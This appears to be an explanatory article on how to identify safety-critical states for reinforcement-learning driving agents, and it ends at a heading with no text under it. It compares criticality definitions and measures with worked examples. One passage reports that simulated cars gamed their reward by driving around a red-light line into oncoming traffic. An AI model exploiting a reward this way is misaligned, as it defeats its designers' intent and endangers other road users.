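# Identifying safety-critical states for reinforcement-learning driving agents

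## How a driving agent learns, and why some moments matter more than others

A driving agent is a computer program that steers a vehicle and sets its speed, on a real road or in a simulator. One way to produce such a program is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for what happens, and shifts its behaviour toward the actions that scored well. Most of its choices matter little. A car on a clear road can drift ten centimetres to the left, or slow by 1 km/h, and still arrive. At a few moments, though, a single choice can determine whether the car crashes, and the situations at those moments are called critical states. Which situations count as critical depends on which actions we consider and how much weight we give each one.

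### One car, ten decisions a second

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars whose agent issues a steering and speed command every tenth of a second. Each command, called an action, combines one of 13 steering angles, from straight ahead to 38 degrees either way, with one of 7 accelerations, from braking at 4 m/s² to speeding up at 4 m/s². The agent therefore has 91 possible actions at each step.

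The state is the car's situation at one moment, including its speed and position, the road, and the traffic around it. An agent rarely observes the full state. The cars in Sisask and colleagues' work receive data on the 63 nearest objects and the 200 nearest pieces of road and road marking, all within 100 m, but no measurement of tyre grip. Simple theory treats the full state as known.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives each action a probability in each state. On a straight road, a well-trained policy might put 90% of the probability on holding course, nearly all the rest on small corrections, and a tiny amount on a sharp turn.

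After each step the agent receives a reward, a number that the designers assign to what just happened. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used a very simple scheme: +1 for reaching the destination, -1 for hitting something or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Sisask and colleagues gave 0.25 for each waypoint on the route and made the collision penalty grow with speed, so that a crash at 25 m/s subtracts up to 3.5, the reward for fourteen waypoints. The agent optimises the reward as written, which may differ from what the designers intended. In Sisask and colleagues' simulator, a red light was a line across the lane entering the junction, and some cars learned to drive around it by swinging into the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the team inspected.

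The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counted for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash five seconds away counts about 60% as much as a crash now.

The action value, written Q, is the expected return if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. It is an expectation because other drivers' behavior and the agent's own later choices are partly random. Suppose a crash gives a reward of -100 and the van in front has begun to brake. If braking now leads to a crash once in a thousand such situations, the action value of braking is -0.1. If accelerating for one step leads to a crash once in fifty, its action value is -2. After that step, the agent follows its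 policy again and can use the next few seconds to recover.

The agent then learns in a loop. It drives for a while under its current policy, and a second neural network, the critic, predicts the return from each state the car passed through. Training makes an action more likely in similar states if it led to a better return than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to a worse one. An action's advantage is the difference between the return expected after taking it and the policy's average return from that state. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm both these teams used, follows this pattern and limits how much each update can change the policy.

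### Reinforcement learning in current driving systems

One current line of work trains the agent from scratch, in simulation, against copies of itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a system built at Apple that runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each, all controlled by a single policy. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without any human driving data. In a long simulated test it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, though the other cars ran the same policy with settings that put safety first, and the team did not test it on real roads. Self-play also produces habits that suit only other copies of the agent. Cornelisse and colleagues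 found that using half an hour of recorded human driving to keep the policy close to human behaviour during training cut the rate of at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic from 2.1% to 0.7%. Gigaflow's results are also hard to reproduce. Sisask and colleagues, who want to put their policies on the streets of Tartu in Estonia, scored about 30 out of 100 on one standard set of simulated routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93.

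The other approach starts from imitation. Copying logged human driving remains the dominant way to train systems that go directly from camera images to a driving plan, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), and reinforcement learning then refines the result. For this refinement, *FocusDrive* (2026) samples a group of candidate plans for the same scene and scores each one for collision avoidance, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. Training then makes the plans that beat the group's average more likely. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which writes out its reasoning before it produces a six-second trajectory, was also trained with imitation first and reinforcement learning second. NVIDIA has run it in a car on city streets, with a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to plan. The second stage can work with little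 feedback. *Poutine* (2025) took first place in that year's Waymo challenge for camera-based driving after fine-tuning on fewer than 500 frames with human preference ratings. However, *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the second stage can pull the policy off course, and that its dependence on the imitating policy often limits performance.

### What makes a state critical

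In *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, Spielberg and Azaria (2019) informally defined the criticality of a state as how much the choice of action in that state influences the return. Their scale runs from 0 to 1. Criticality is 0 when only one action is available or when every action leads to the same expected return. It is near 1 when some actions lead to a very good outcome and others to a very bad one.

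Spielberg and Azaria give the example of a driving lesson. A student approaches an obstacle in the road, and her teacher tells her to watch out, without saying whether to slow down, steer left or steer right. The warning still helps her in two ways. She pays more attention at once, which makes her more likely to avoid the obstacle. And if she hits it anyway, she will understand that she probably went wrong at the moment of the warning (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022, *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*). An agent that learns from rewards also has to work out where it went wrong, because the penalty arrives at the impact and the bad decision may have come dozens of steps earlier.

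A scene can be dangerous without being critical in this sense, because the agent may have no choice that matters. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed road users from a scene one at a time and recorded how the critic's predicted return and the policy's choice of action changed. When the agent was waiting in a queue at a red light, a car speeding toward the queue lowered the predicted return, but the policy's action might stay the same if the agent had no way to reduce the danger.

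Flaws in the reward also become flaws in the definition. In the Tartu simulator, a car that has learned to drive around the red line gets no penalty for running the light. Criticality computed from its returns could therefore be near zero at a junction where a human examiner would fail a driver.

### What a criticality judgement is for

Someone who supervises driving agents needs to know when to look. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, which is too many for a person to review, and a fleet makes far more. A criticality signal could direct the supervisor's attention to the few seconds in which an intervention would change the outcome. The signal has to be sparing, because the supervisor will soon ignore it if every stretch of open road sets it off.

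An engineer debugging a crash works backwards to find the last state in which a different action would have prevented the crash. This state usually comes before the last action, because by then the collision may have been unavoidable. A criticality measure is a way to search the log for this state.

Explaining a policy to an outsider also requires choosing which moments to show. A safety assessor or passenger learns almost nothing about how the agent behaves in difficult situations from an hour of uneventful motorway driving. They learn more from seeing what the agent did in a few moments when the choice of action mattered, provided the measure has picked the right moments.

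Developers can also use criticality to decide where to train and where to test, and experiments have tried it for training. Spielberg and Azaria introduced the concept for this purpose. When an agent revises its estimate of an action's value, it must choose how many steps of real experience to use before relying on its existing estimates. Their algorithm adds up the criticality of the states that follow and stops when the total reaches 1, so one update can span a long stretch in which nothing is at stake. They tested it on a small tennis game, setting criticality to 1 while the ball approached the agent and 0 while it moved away. The agent drew level with its computer opponent about twice as fast as one using a standard method. However, the researchers could set criticality by hand because the game was simple, and driving has no such rule.

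Gigaflow does something close to this automatically. Late in training, most of its data is orderly driving in a straight line between junctions, where the critic already predicts the return well and there is little left to learn. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discard every sample whose advantage is smaller in magnitude than 1% of a running average of the largest advantages. This removes about 80% of the data and raises training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps a second. The group comparison in *FocusDrive* has a similar effect, since a scene in which all sampled plans score the same contributes nothing to the update. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) relies on human judgement instead. An expert takes over when the agent is about to fail, and the agent later practises in simulated reconstructions of those scenes.

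None of these methods fully measures criticality. The Gigaflow filter scores only the action the car took, whereas criticality depends on all the actions it could have taken. The filter will normally drop a moment on an empty road from the training data if the car keeps straight, but would keep the same moment if the car happened to turn hard and hit a wall.

Much the same reasoning applies to testing. A tester with limited simulator hours would rather spend them on states where a wrong action has serious consequences than on kilometres of open road, and needs a way to tell the two apart.

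### Two states with ten actions each

We can compare measures of criticality by hand using two small examples. In each state, the agent has ten actions, each a combination of steering and speed. An action returns 0 if it ends safely and -100 if it ends in a crash. The examples ignore progress, comfort and discounting, so every action value is either 0 or -100.

In the empty-road state, the car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) along a straight lane with no traffic and a wall on either side. Nine of the ten actions hold course, make small corrections or change speed modestly, and all nine keep the car on the road. The tenth is a hard turn that sends it into a wall.

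In the emergency state, the same car is moving at the same speed, but a lorry has stopped in the lane ahead. The lorry is so close that only immediate full braking will stop the car in time, and the other nine actions end in a crash.

| | Empty-road state | Emergency state |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | 25 m/s, no traffic, walls beside the lane | 25 m/s, stopped lorry ahead |
| Actions that return 0 | 9 | 1 (full braking) |
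| Actions that return -100 | 1 (hard turn) | 9 |

For now, the first example assumes that one step of hard turning is enough to cause a crash, though this might not be true of a real car. A step lasts a tenth of a second, in which the car moves 2.5 m forward, and a policy that took over again immediately afterwards might well steer back into the lane.

The emergency state is critical on any reading of the definition, and a driving teacher would be shouting a warning. It is less clear whether the empty-road state is critical. One wrong action there has equally bad consequences, but the teacher would probably not be paying close attention.

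## The argument that an empty road is a critical state

The empty-road example comes from a short passage by Spielberg and Azaria, near the end of the paper that introduced criticality. They admit there that it is not always obvious which states to call critical. A car on a straight road with no traffic seems to be in a non-critical state. But a driver who suddenly turns the wheel may hit a wall and receive a negative reward, which implies, they write, that the state was critical after all. Set out as an argument, the passage runs as follows:

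1. A state is critical if the choice of action in it strongly changes the return.
2. On an empty road, the driver can turn the wheel sharply, and the car then hits a wall.
3. If the driver holds course, the car stays safe.
4. The choice of action therefore strongly changes the return, and the empty road is a critical state.

Spielberg and Azaria present this as a difficulty for their own definition. They conclude that some domains may need a refined concept of criticality, and suggest giving more weight to plausible actions, perhaps based on the agent's current behavior.

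The difficulty did not come up in the experiments, because the agent could do nothing of consequence in the uncritical states of the test games. In one game, the agent followed a branching route and had only one available action at most positions. In another, it fired one bullet at a moving target and could not influence the bullet afterwards. The tennis game was similar whenever the ball was travelling away from the agent. A car at speed is almost never in such a state, because steering always affects its path.

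### A highway with no vehicles nearby

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) use nearly the same scene as their example of a non-critical state in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. They wanted to help people decide how far to trust a robot by showing them the few states in which its choice of action matters. In their example, a car is driving down a highway with no vehicles nearby, and it does not matter whether it keeps its speed, speeds up or slows down slightly, or turns slightly to either side. If the vehicle directly in front slams on its brakes, the car must slow down at once, so that state is critical.

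Their description of the open highway includes only small actions. These would all fall among the nine safe actions of the empty-road state, and the tenth action, the hard turn, is missing. With only the nine safe actions, the best and worst returns are both 0. Including the hard turn lowers the worst return to -100. The two papers' conclusions can therefore both be right, because they concern different sets of actions.

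Huang and colleagues do not explain why they consider only slight changes in their example, though presumably a sensible driver would make only slight changes on such a road. Their calculation also includes large changes. In their driving simulator, the agent controls only the steering, and they divided its range evenly into 200 possible changes of angle. Their measure compares the best of these with the average of all 200, so the largest changes count as much as the smallest. If a large change would have caused a crash on an open stretch of their simulated road, it would have raised the criticality score there.

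### Testing the premises

The agent's designer partly determines whether a hard turn is available. The cars that Sisask and colleagues trained can command a steering angle of 38 degrees at every step. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) tested a highway policy with only five commands: change lane left, change lane right, accelerate, brake, or do nothing. In the middle lane of an empty three-lane highway, none of the five should end in a crash. The same stretch of road, with the same car and the same walls, could therefore be critical only for the agent whose designer let it set the steering angle.

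The premise that the turn ends in a wall also requires a wall beside the road, but a road can be empty of traffic without having one. On a dry salt flat, the same turn would delay the car by a few seconds. The turn must also last long enough for the car to reach the wall, which is only an assumption in the ten-action example.

Spielberg and Azaria's informal definition can be read in two ways. Under the first reading, a state is critical if some available action is much worse than another, so the empty road qualifies because of a single bad action. Under the second, a state is critical if an agent that chooses carelessly is likely to lose a lot. Only the emergency clearly qualifies under this reading, because an agent that picks one of the ten actions at random crashes 90% of the time there and 10% of the time on the empty road.

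The story of the driving lesson supports the second reading. The teacher's warning is useful because the student might otherwise make a mistake. On an empty road she will keep away from the wall anyway, and repeated warnings would only distract her. An agent at the start of training, however, still has to learn that hard turns end in walls, and an empty road is one place where it can learn this.

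### If almost every moment at speed is critical

The main objection to the argument is that it would make almost every moment of driving critical. A car at 25 m/s nearly always has a wall, a ditch, a tree or an oncoming lane within reach, so some steering command would nearly always cause a crash. The exceptions would be moments when the car is standing still with nothing close by, or when a crash is already certain. A supervisor who asked for the critical moments in an hour of driving would get back almost all 36,000 decisions.

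The label would also stop being useful for its original purpose. If every state has a criticality of 1, the running total in Spielberg and Azaria's learning algorithm reaches its limit at the next step, and the algorithm becomes the ordinary one-step method it was meant to improve on. Because their branching-route game had long stretches with a criticality of 0, their algorithm found the best route almost immediately, while the ordinary method needed about 7,000 attempts to settle on it.

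Huang and colleagues encountered a similar problem with a different cause. An agent trained only to maximise its return may learn an almost deterministic policy, which gives one action nearly all the probability on an open road as well as in an emergency. All states then look critical if criticality is measured by how strongly the policy favours one action. They therefore used a training method that also rewards the agent for acting randomly, so that the policy does not strongly favour any action where the choice has little effect on the return.

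They also ranked states instead of using a fixed threshold. From 10,000 recorded steps per policy, they took the 10% with the highest criticality, sorted these into ten groups of similar states, and showed people the top state from each group. Ranking always produces a short list, even when scores are high overall, but it also produces a list for a drive in which nothing happened. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, the top 10% is 3,600 decisions an hour before any grouping.

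The objection is that a "critical" label can't direct anyone's attention if it applies to nearly every state. This doesn't make any of the argument's premises false. Perhaps any moment of driving at 90 km/h between two walls could go badly wrong, and people forget this because they are good at it.

A defender of the argument can reply that some drivers do make the hard turn. An agent that is still exploring does so by design. In several of Spielberg and Azaria's experiments, for instance, agents chose a random action one time in ten. With ten actions to choose from, such an agent would pick the hard turn in 1% of its steps. At ten steps a second, it would have a 63% chance of making the turn at least once within ten seconds, and in the simplified example one such turn is enough to hit the wall. An agent that chose all its actions at random would have a 65% chance of hitting the wall within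 one second.

Agents that have finished training can also go wrong. One that mistakes a shadow for a barrier may swerve to avoid it. Disturbances such as a burst tyre or a faulty steering motor can also turn the car into a wall without any command from the agent.

The reply works for these agents, but it makes the argument depend on how likely a particular driver is to turn, where the original version needed only the fact that the car can turn. That likelihood varies enormously. A policy that makes the hard turn once in a billion steps would do so about once in 28,000 hours of driving, so under this argument a supervisor would have little reason to watch that car on an empty road. An exploring agent on the same road would need watching all the time.

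### Four notions and five cases

Some of the disagreement comes from the word itself. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, note that both researchers and industry define criticality in different ways. They adopt a definition from earlier work in traffic engineering: "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued". This covers everyone in the scene and concerns what will happen if things go on as they are. Spielberg and Azaria's notion covers one agent and concerns how much its next action could change. It helps to keep four notions apart:

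- A state is critical if the agent's choice of action makes a large difference to the return.
- A state is risky if a crash is likely when the agent goes on driving as it now does.
- A state is a dead end if every available action leads to the crash, whatever the agent does later.
- A state is critical in the traffic-engineering sense if the road users in the scene together face a high risk should the situation continue.

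The table applies the four notions to five cases.

| Case | Critical | Risky | Dead end | Critical in traffic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, careful policy | Only if the hard turn counts | No | No | No |
| Emergency with stopped lorry | Yes | Only if the policy may fail to brake | No | Yes |
| Car boxed in by steady traffic | Yes | No | No | No, while the gaps hold |
| Skid that no action can correct | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
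| Empty road, policy about to swerve | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the prediction |

Du and Driggs-Campbell give the example of the boxed-in car in their work on finding failures of driving policies in simulation. The car follows another at an acceptable distance, with more cars to its left and right. Holding its speed is safe, but accelerating or changing lane leads to a collision, so the choice of action matters a great deal. To an observer, the situation may look as calm as the empty road, but the bad actions are more ordinary, since drivers change lane all the time. A rule that ignores outlandish actions would therefore exclude the hard turn on the empty road but leave most of the boxed-in car's criticality.

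Du and Driggs-Campbell also point out the opposite case. When a collision is imminent, every action may have about the same value, and a measure based on differences between action values then classifies the state as not critical. The skid in the table is an example if every crash has the same penalty. If the penalty grows with speed, as in the reward used by Sisask and colleagues, braking during the skid could still improve the return considerably. The state would then be both a dead end and critical.

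For the traffic-engineering notion, the result depends on how one predicts what happens next. Time to collision, a widely used metric, is the time until the vehicles would meet under a simple model of their motion, often one in which they keep their current speed and direction. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 39 m to stop from 25 m/s. If the lorry in the emergency is 39 m ahead, the time to collision is about 1.6 seconds. On the empty road and in steady traffic, the model predicts no collision, so the time to collision is infinite. An infinite value does not guarantee safety. Westhofen and colleagues warn that at intersections, a model that treats each vehicle as a single point gives infinity in many scenes, because it rarely predicts that two vehicles will be at exactly the same point at once.

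The swerving policy shows the same weakness more clearly. Suppose it gives the hard turn a 90% probability at the next step. A model that assumes constant speed and direction still predicts no collision, but a prediction made with the policy itself would have the car hit the wall nine times out of ten. *Towards Safe and Sustainable Autonomous Vehicles Using Environmentally-Friendly Criticality Metrics* (2022), an article from the German Aerospace Center, applies the traffic-engineering definition to reinforcement learning and discusses this mismatch. Prediction models usually fix every vehicle's behavior in advance, whereas a learning agent's policy changes during training. The article keeps the prediction model and the policy strictly separate and leaves open whether to merge them.

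The same case also causes trouble for criticality in Spielberg and Azaria's sense if it is calculated from the agent's own action values. Suppose the policy is certain to swerve, and would swerve at the next step if the car were held straight for this one. Holding course would then only delay the crash by a tenth of a second. An action value assumes that the agent follows its own policy afterwards, so all ten action values would be about -100 and the calculated criticality would be close to zero, on a road where a competent driver has nine safe actions. Spielberg and Azaria avoid this by basing criticality on the returns available to the best possible policy.

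In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that existing methods for safe learning become too cautious because they judge a state's safety by the policy the agent uses for its task. They train a second policy that ignores the task and only tries to avoid harm. In settings where each action has only one possible outcome, they can use this second policy's expected cost to identify dead ends. By that test, the skidding car is in a dead end, but the car that is about to swerve is not, because a better driver could still save it.

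### Dead ends and a cap on exploration

In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) studied dead ends because dead ends waste an exploring agent's time. They define a dead end as a state from which every possible course of events reaches an undesired final state, with probability 1, in a finite number of steps. The agent receives a signal when it reaches the final state but none when it enters the dead end, which may happen much earlier. For example, an agent that falls off a bridge in a video game may keep choosing actions throughout the fall.

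Their remedy is a condition on the policy that they call security. An action that is likely to lead to a dead end must be correspondingly unlikely to be chosen. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020), in the patent application *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, state it formally. For any number λ between 0 and 1:

if P(dead end | s, a) ≥ 1 - λ, then π(s, a) ≤ λ

Here P(dead end | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to a dead end, and π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses that action. If an action leads to a dead end 80% of the time, the agent may choose it at most 20% of the time.

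The agent does not know these probabilities at first, so it learns a second set of action values with a reward of its own: -1 for reaching an undesired final state, 0 for everything else, and no discounting. Call these values q. They lie between -1 and 0, and a policy is secure if it satisfies

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + q(s, a)

once the agent has learned q correctly. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, give the formula a plain interpretation. The value of -q is the lowest probability of a bad outcome that remains after the action, even if every later decision is the best possible. The cap, 1 + q, is therefore the highest remaining chance of a good outcome.

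At the start, q is 0 for every action and the agent may try anything. As it learns, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to that action's cap, 1 + q. On the empty road, the hard turn ends with q = -1 and a cap of 0, while the other nine actions keep a cap of 1. The agent then never makes the hard turn and picks each of the others with a probability of one in nine. In the emergency, only full braking keeps a cap above 0, so the agent always brakes fully. In a dead end, every cap is 0 but the agent still has to act, so the method lets it choose among all actions with equal probability.

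The agent usually has to crash before it learns which actions to avoid, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so on a street. The 2021 study avoided this trial and error by learning from existing records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. It estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival.

The medical paper also suggests that the states next to dead ends may be the most critical ones to flag, since they may offer the last chance to prevent failure. In the ten-action examples, both the empty road and the emergency are next to dead ends, because a single step can make the crash unavoidable in either state. The difference is that only one of the ten actions does this on the empty road, while nine do in the emergency.

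The cap rules out the hard turn, so the empty road doesn't need to be flagged as critical. The nine remaining actions there all return 0, which gives the state a criticality of 0, as the driving teacher would expect. But ruling out actions in the same way in the emergency leaves only full braking, and a state with one available action also has a criticality of 0 on Spielberg and Azaria's scale.

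## Four ways to measure how much the choice of action matters

A useful measure of criticality has to include the bad actions and combine ten action values into one number. The range, the variance and the gap between the best value and the average all use the action values. Entropy uses the policy's action probabilities instead.

### Range: the best action against the worst

The simplest formula subtracts the lowest action value in a state from the highest:

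range(s) = max Q(s, a) - min Q(s, a)

*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) calls this figure the importance of a state. In the paper, a trained agent teaches another agent by suggesting actions, with a limit on the number of suggestions. The limit in the Pac-Man experiments was 1,000, roughly half the steps in one well-played game, so the teacher had to choose when to give advice. A wrong move near a ghost can end the game, while many other moves hardly affect the score. The teacher calculated the range from its own action values and gave advice only in states where the range reached a threshold.

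When teacher and student used the same learning algorithm and the same description of the game, this rule worked slightly but consistently better than giving all the advice at the start. Correcting the student only when it was about to make a mistake in an important state worked better still. Even in states with a large range, advice was often unnecessary because the student was already going to choose correctly.

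Torrey and Taylor, who used the formula for teaching on a budget, credit it to Clouse's 1996 doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. Clouse used the range of a learner's own action values to estimate the learner's confidence. If the values are close together, the learner may not yet have learned which action is best, and it should ask for help. In a fully trained agent, close values mean that the choice of action makes little difference.

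*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) tested both interpretations in Pac-Man. Under one rule the student asked for the teacher's attention when its own range was above 50, and under another when it was below 30. Both rules sped up learning compared with no advice, with no statistically significant difference between them. A third rule, which used the teacher's range and corrected only mistakes, gave an average score of 3,056 after 200 training games, against 2,688 for the next best rule. This suggests that the range computed by an agent that is still learning is a poor guide to importance.

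In the worked examples, the range is 0 - (-100) = 100 for both the empty road and the emergency. One crashing action and one safe action are enough to produce the full score, and the other eight don't affect it. The formula in effect assumes that the student will take the worst available action, which *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes as pessimistic. Under that assumption, the two states are equally serious. For a competent driver, however, the assumption is far more realistic in the emergency than on the empty road.

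### Variance: how far the action values spread

The variance is the average squared distance of the action values from their mean. Spielberg and Azaria proposed it, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that an agent could estimate criticality without asking a person. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2020) derives the same formula from the uncertainty in the return.

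Before the agent acts, its return is uncertain for two reasons: nobody has fixed the action yet, and chance will play a part afterwards. Choosing an action removes the first kind of uncertainty. Karino and colleagues define state importance, SI, as the resulting drop in the variance of the return R:

SI(s) = Var[R | s] - E_a[Var[R | s, a]]

The first term is the variance before the choice. The second is the variance that remains after it, averaged over actions drawn from a distribution p(a|s). A standard result, the law of total variance, splits the first term in two:

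Var[R | s] = Var_a[E[R | s, a]] + E_a[Var[R | s, a]]

The last term here cancels the one subtracted above. The expected return after an action, E[R | s, a], is the action value, so what remains is

SI(s) = Var_a[Q(s, a)]

The subtraction removes variance that is due to chance rather than the choice of action. Suppose a damaged bridge will collapse under the car half the time, whatever the driver does. The return is 0 or -100 with equal probability, so its variance is 2,500. The variance is still 2,500 after every possible action, so subtracting one from the other gives a state importance of 0.

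The derivation works for any distribution p(a|s), including the agent's own action probabilities. Karino and colleagues chose a uniform distribution, which gives every action the same weight, because they wanted to count the effect of all available actions.

The measure determined how much a learning agent explored. States in the top 10% by importance counted as critical. In those states, the agent had a 95% probability of taking the action it currently estimated to be best. It explored more in other states.

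Their first test was a maze of 121 cells in which the agent could move up, down, left or right. Cliffs filled the centre column except for one gap, which the agent had to pass through to reach the goal. It received +1 for reaching the goal and -1 for stepping onto a cliff. Over 100 runs with each method, the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 with ordinary random exploration to 6,450 with the new rule. The team kept the overall amount of exploration about equal, so the gain came mainly from where the agent explored.

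The gap had the highest importance of any cell, but the top 10% of the 121 cells also includes about 11 others. These were probably alongside the cliffs, according to a simplified calculation. If every safe move is worth +1 and every fatal move −1, the gap has a variance of 1, because two of its four moves lead onto a cliff. Each of the 20 cells alongside the cliffs has one fatal move in four and a variance of 0.75. Everywhere else the variance is 0. Most of the critical cells would then resemble the empty road, with a safe way forward and a deadly move to one side. It makes sense to call these cells critical for an exploring agent.

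The method also worked in larger problems. In the Atari game Breakout, where the agent moves a paddle to return a ball, the method scored higher than ordinary exploration for the last 97.5% of training. The critical states included moments when the paddle had to move toward the ball. A state was no longer critical once the agent was certain to hit the ball. For a simulated two-legged walker with continuous controls, Karino and colleagues estimated the variance from 1,000 actions drawn uniformly from the permitted range. Their method did better than both comparison methods in the last 63% of training.

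These results show that variance can help an agent learn. They don't show that it ranks driving situations correctly, and the worked examples reveal a problem. On the empty road the mean action value is -10. Nine actions lie 10 above it and one lies 90 below, so the variance is

(9 × 10² + 1 × 90²) / 10 = 900

In the emergency the mean is -90. Nine actions lie 10 below it and one lies 90 above, so the variance is again 900. With only two possible outcomes, the variance is the same whether one action in ten leads to a crash or nine do. It peaks at 2,500 when five of the ten actions lead to a crash, so a state with five safe actions would rank above the emergency, which has only one.

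Spielberg and Azaria (2022) remark that the variance might be low on an empty road, since modest changes in speed or steering have no meaningful effect. It is low compared with a state where half the actions crash. But the lorry emergency has the same low variance, so a threshold that excludes the empty road would also exclude the emergency.

### Best minus average: the cost of acting at random

In their work on trust in robots, Huang and colleagues define critical states as those in which acting randomly gives a much worse result than acting optimally. Their formula follows directly from this, with |A| standing for the number of actions:

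best minus average(s) = max Q(s, a) - (1/|A|) Σ Q(s, a)

A state is critical if the result is above a chosen threshold.

On the empty road, the best action value is 0 and the average is -10, so the difference is 10. In the emergency, the best value is also 0 but the average is -90, so the difference is 90. Any threshold between 10 and 90 separates the two states, but neither the range nor the variance can separate them.

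These figures are the expected loss, relative to the best action, if an otherwise perfect driver makes one decision by choosing an action uniformly at random. The range is the expected loss if that driver chooses the worst action instead.

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) measures criticality by how much return an agent loses when random actions replace its own. It rejects a definition based on variance after comparing two states with 21 actions each. In the first, the policy's action returns 100 and the other 20 actions return -100. In the second, the returns range from -100 to 100 in steps of 10, and the policy again takes the action that returns 100. Variance is a poor substitute for expected loss here because it is higher in the second state, even though a random action loses more return on average in the first.

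| | One good action, twenty bad | Evenly spaced returns |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 200 | 200 |
| Variance | 1,814 | 3,667 |
| Best minus average | 190 | 100 |

The variance is twice as high in the evenly spaced state, although the loss from a random action is much smaller there. Grushin and colleagues give the loss as 100 in that state and 200 in the other, but they counted the policy's own action as a possible random pick only for the 100. Including it for both states gives 100 and 190, as in the table, and excluding it gives 105 and 200. The evenly spaced state has the smaller loss either way.

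Variance is misleading here because it measures distance from the mean. When 20 of 21 actions are bad, the mean is bad too, and most actions lie close to it. Similarly, the nine crashing actions in the emergency are only 10 away from the mean. To measure how much harm a mistake would do, a driver has to compare those actions with full braking.

Grushin and colleagues also rejected a definition that replaces the agent's action with the worst one, because the agent has to identify the worst action from its own estimates. If that action is actually harmless, the state will look safer than it is. They still used the range as a quick estimate while the agent is running, because calculating the expected loss properly requires many simulations of the future.

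Best minus average also has a weakness, because it measures expected loss, which can be high even when no action would be disastrous. Suppose a car is approaching a motorway exit, and nine of its ten actions would miss the exit, losing 20 points for the detour. Best minus average is 18, compared with 10 for the empty road, where one action is fatal. The range would rank the empty road first (100 to 20), as would the variance (900 to 36). A supervisor who cares only about crashes could avoid this problem by calculating best minus average from a return that counts only crashes.

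### Entropy: how strongly the policy prefers some actions

Huang and colleagues' other measure doesn't need action values. Entropy describes how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H(s) = -Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if one action has all the probability and about 2.3 if ten actions share it equally. A state counts as critical when the entropy is below a threshold. This assumes that a policy strongly favors one action only where the choice matters.

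This holds only if training also rewards randomness. Otherwise the policy may always hold course on the empty road, with an entropy of 0 there as in the emergency. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises the expected sum of

γᵗ [rₜ + α H(sₜ)]

over all time steps t, where α sets the value of randomness relative to reward. Huang and colleagues trained their driving policies with soft actor-critic, an algorithm of this kind.

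For a single decision with known action values, the best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). With α = 10, the policy makes the hard turn on the empty road about once in 200,000 decisions and otherwise chooses equally among the nine safe actions, so the entropy is 2.2, close to the maximum. In the emergency, it brakes fully 99.96% of the time, and the entropy is below 0.01. Entropy separates the two states as clearly as best minus average does.

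However, the result depends on α, which the designer chooses and which sets how large a difference in return must be to noticeably affect the policy. Suppose holding course on the empty road earns one point more than each of the other eight safe actions because it is more comfortable. With α = 10, this hardly changes the entropy. With α = 0.1, the policy holds course almost every time, the entropy falls below 0.01, and the empty road looks as critical as the emergency.

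The result also depends on how the probabilities are summarised. For one type of agent, Grushin and colleagues subtracted the smallest log probability from the largest. In a policy of the exponential form above, this difference equals the range divided by α. With α = 10, it is 10 in both worked examples, so, like the range, it does not distinguish the states, although the entropy of the same policy does.

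In practice, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable than entropy, because a policy may collect the bonus for randomness without acting randomly. They mention action clipping as an example. Their simulator accepted steering changes between -1 and 1. If a simulator turns every larger number into 1, a policy can spread its probability over numbers from 1 to 5 and still produce the same full steering change each time. An emergency in which the car must steer as hard as possible could then appear uncritical, because the entropy is high even though the car's behaviour is completely predictable.

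Entropy still has practical advantages. It requires only the policy's output, and it applies directly to continuous controls, whereas best minus average requires the designer to divide the range into separate actions first. Low entropy also shows where the policy has learned to strongly favour an action, whether that action is correct, such as braking for a lorry, or a mistake, such as swerving into a wall.

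### The same road with different controls

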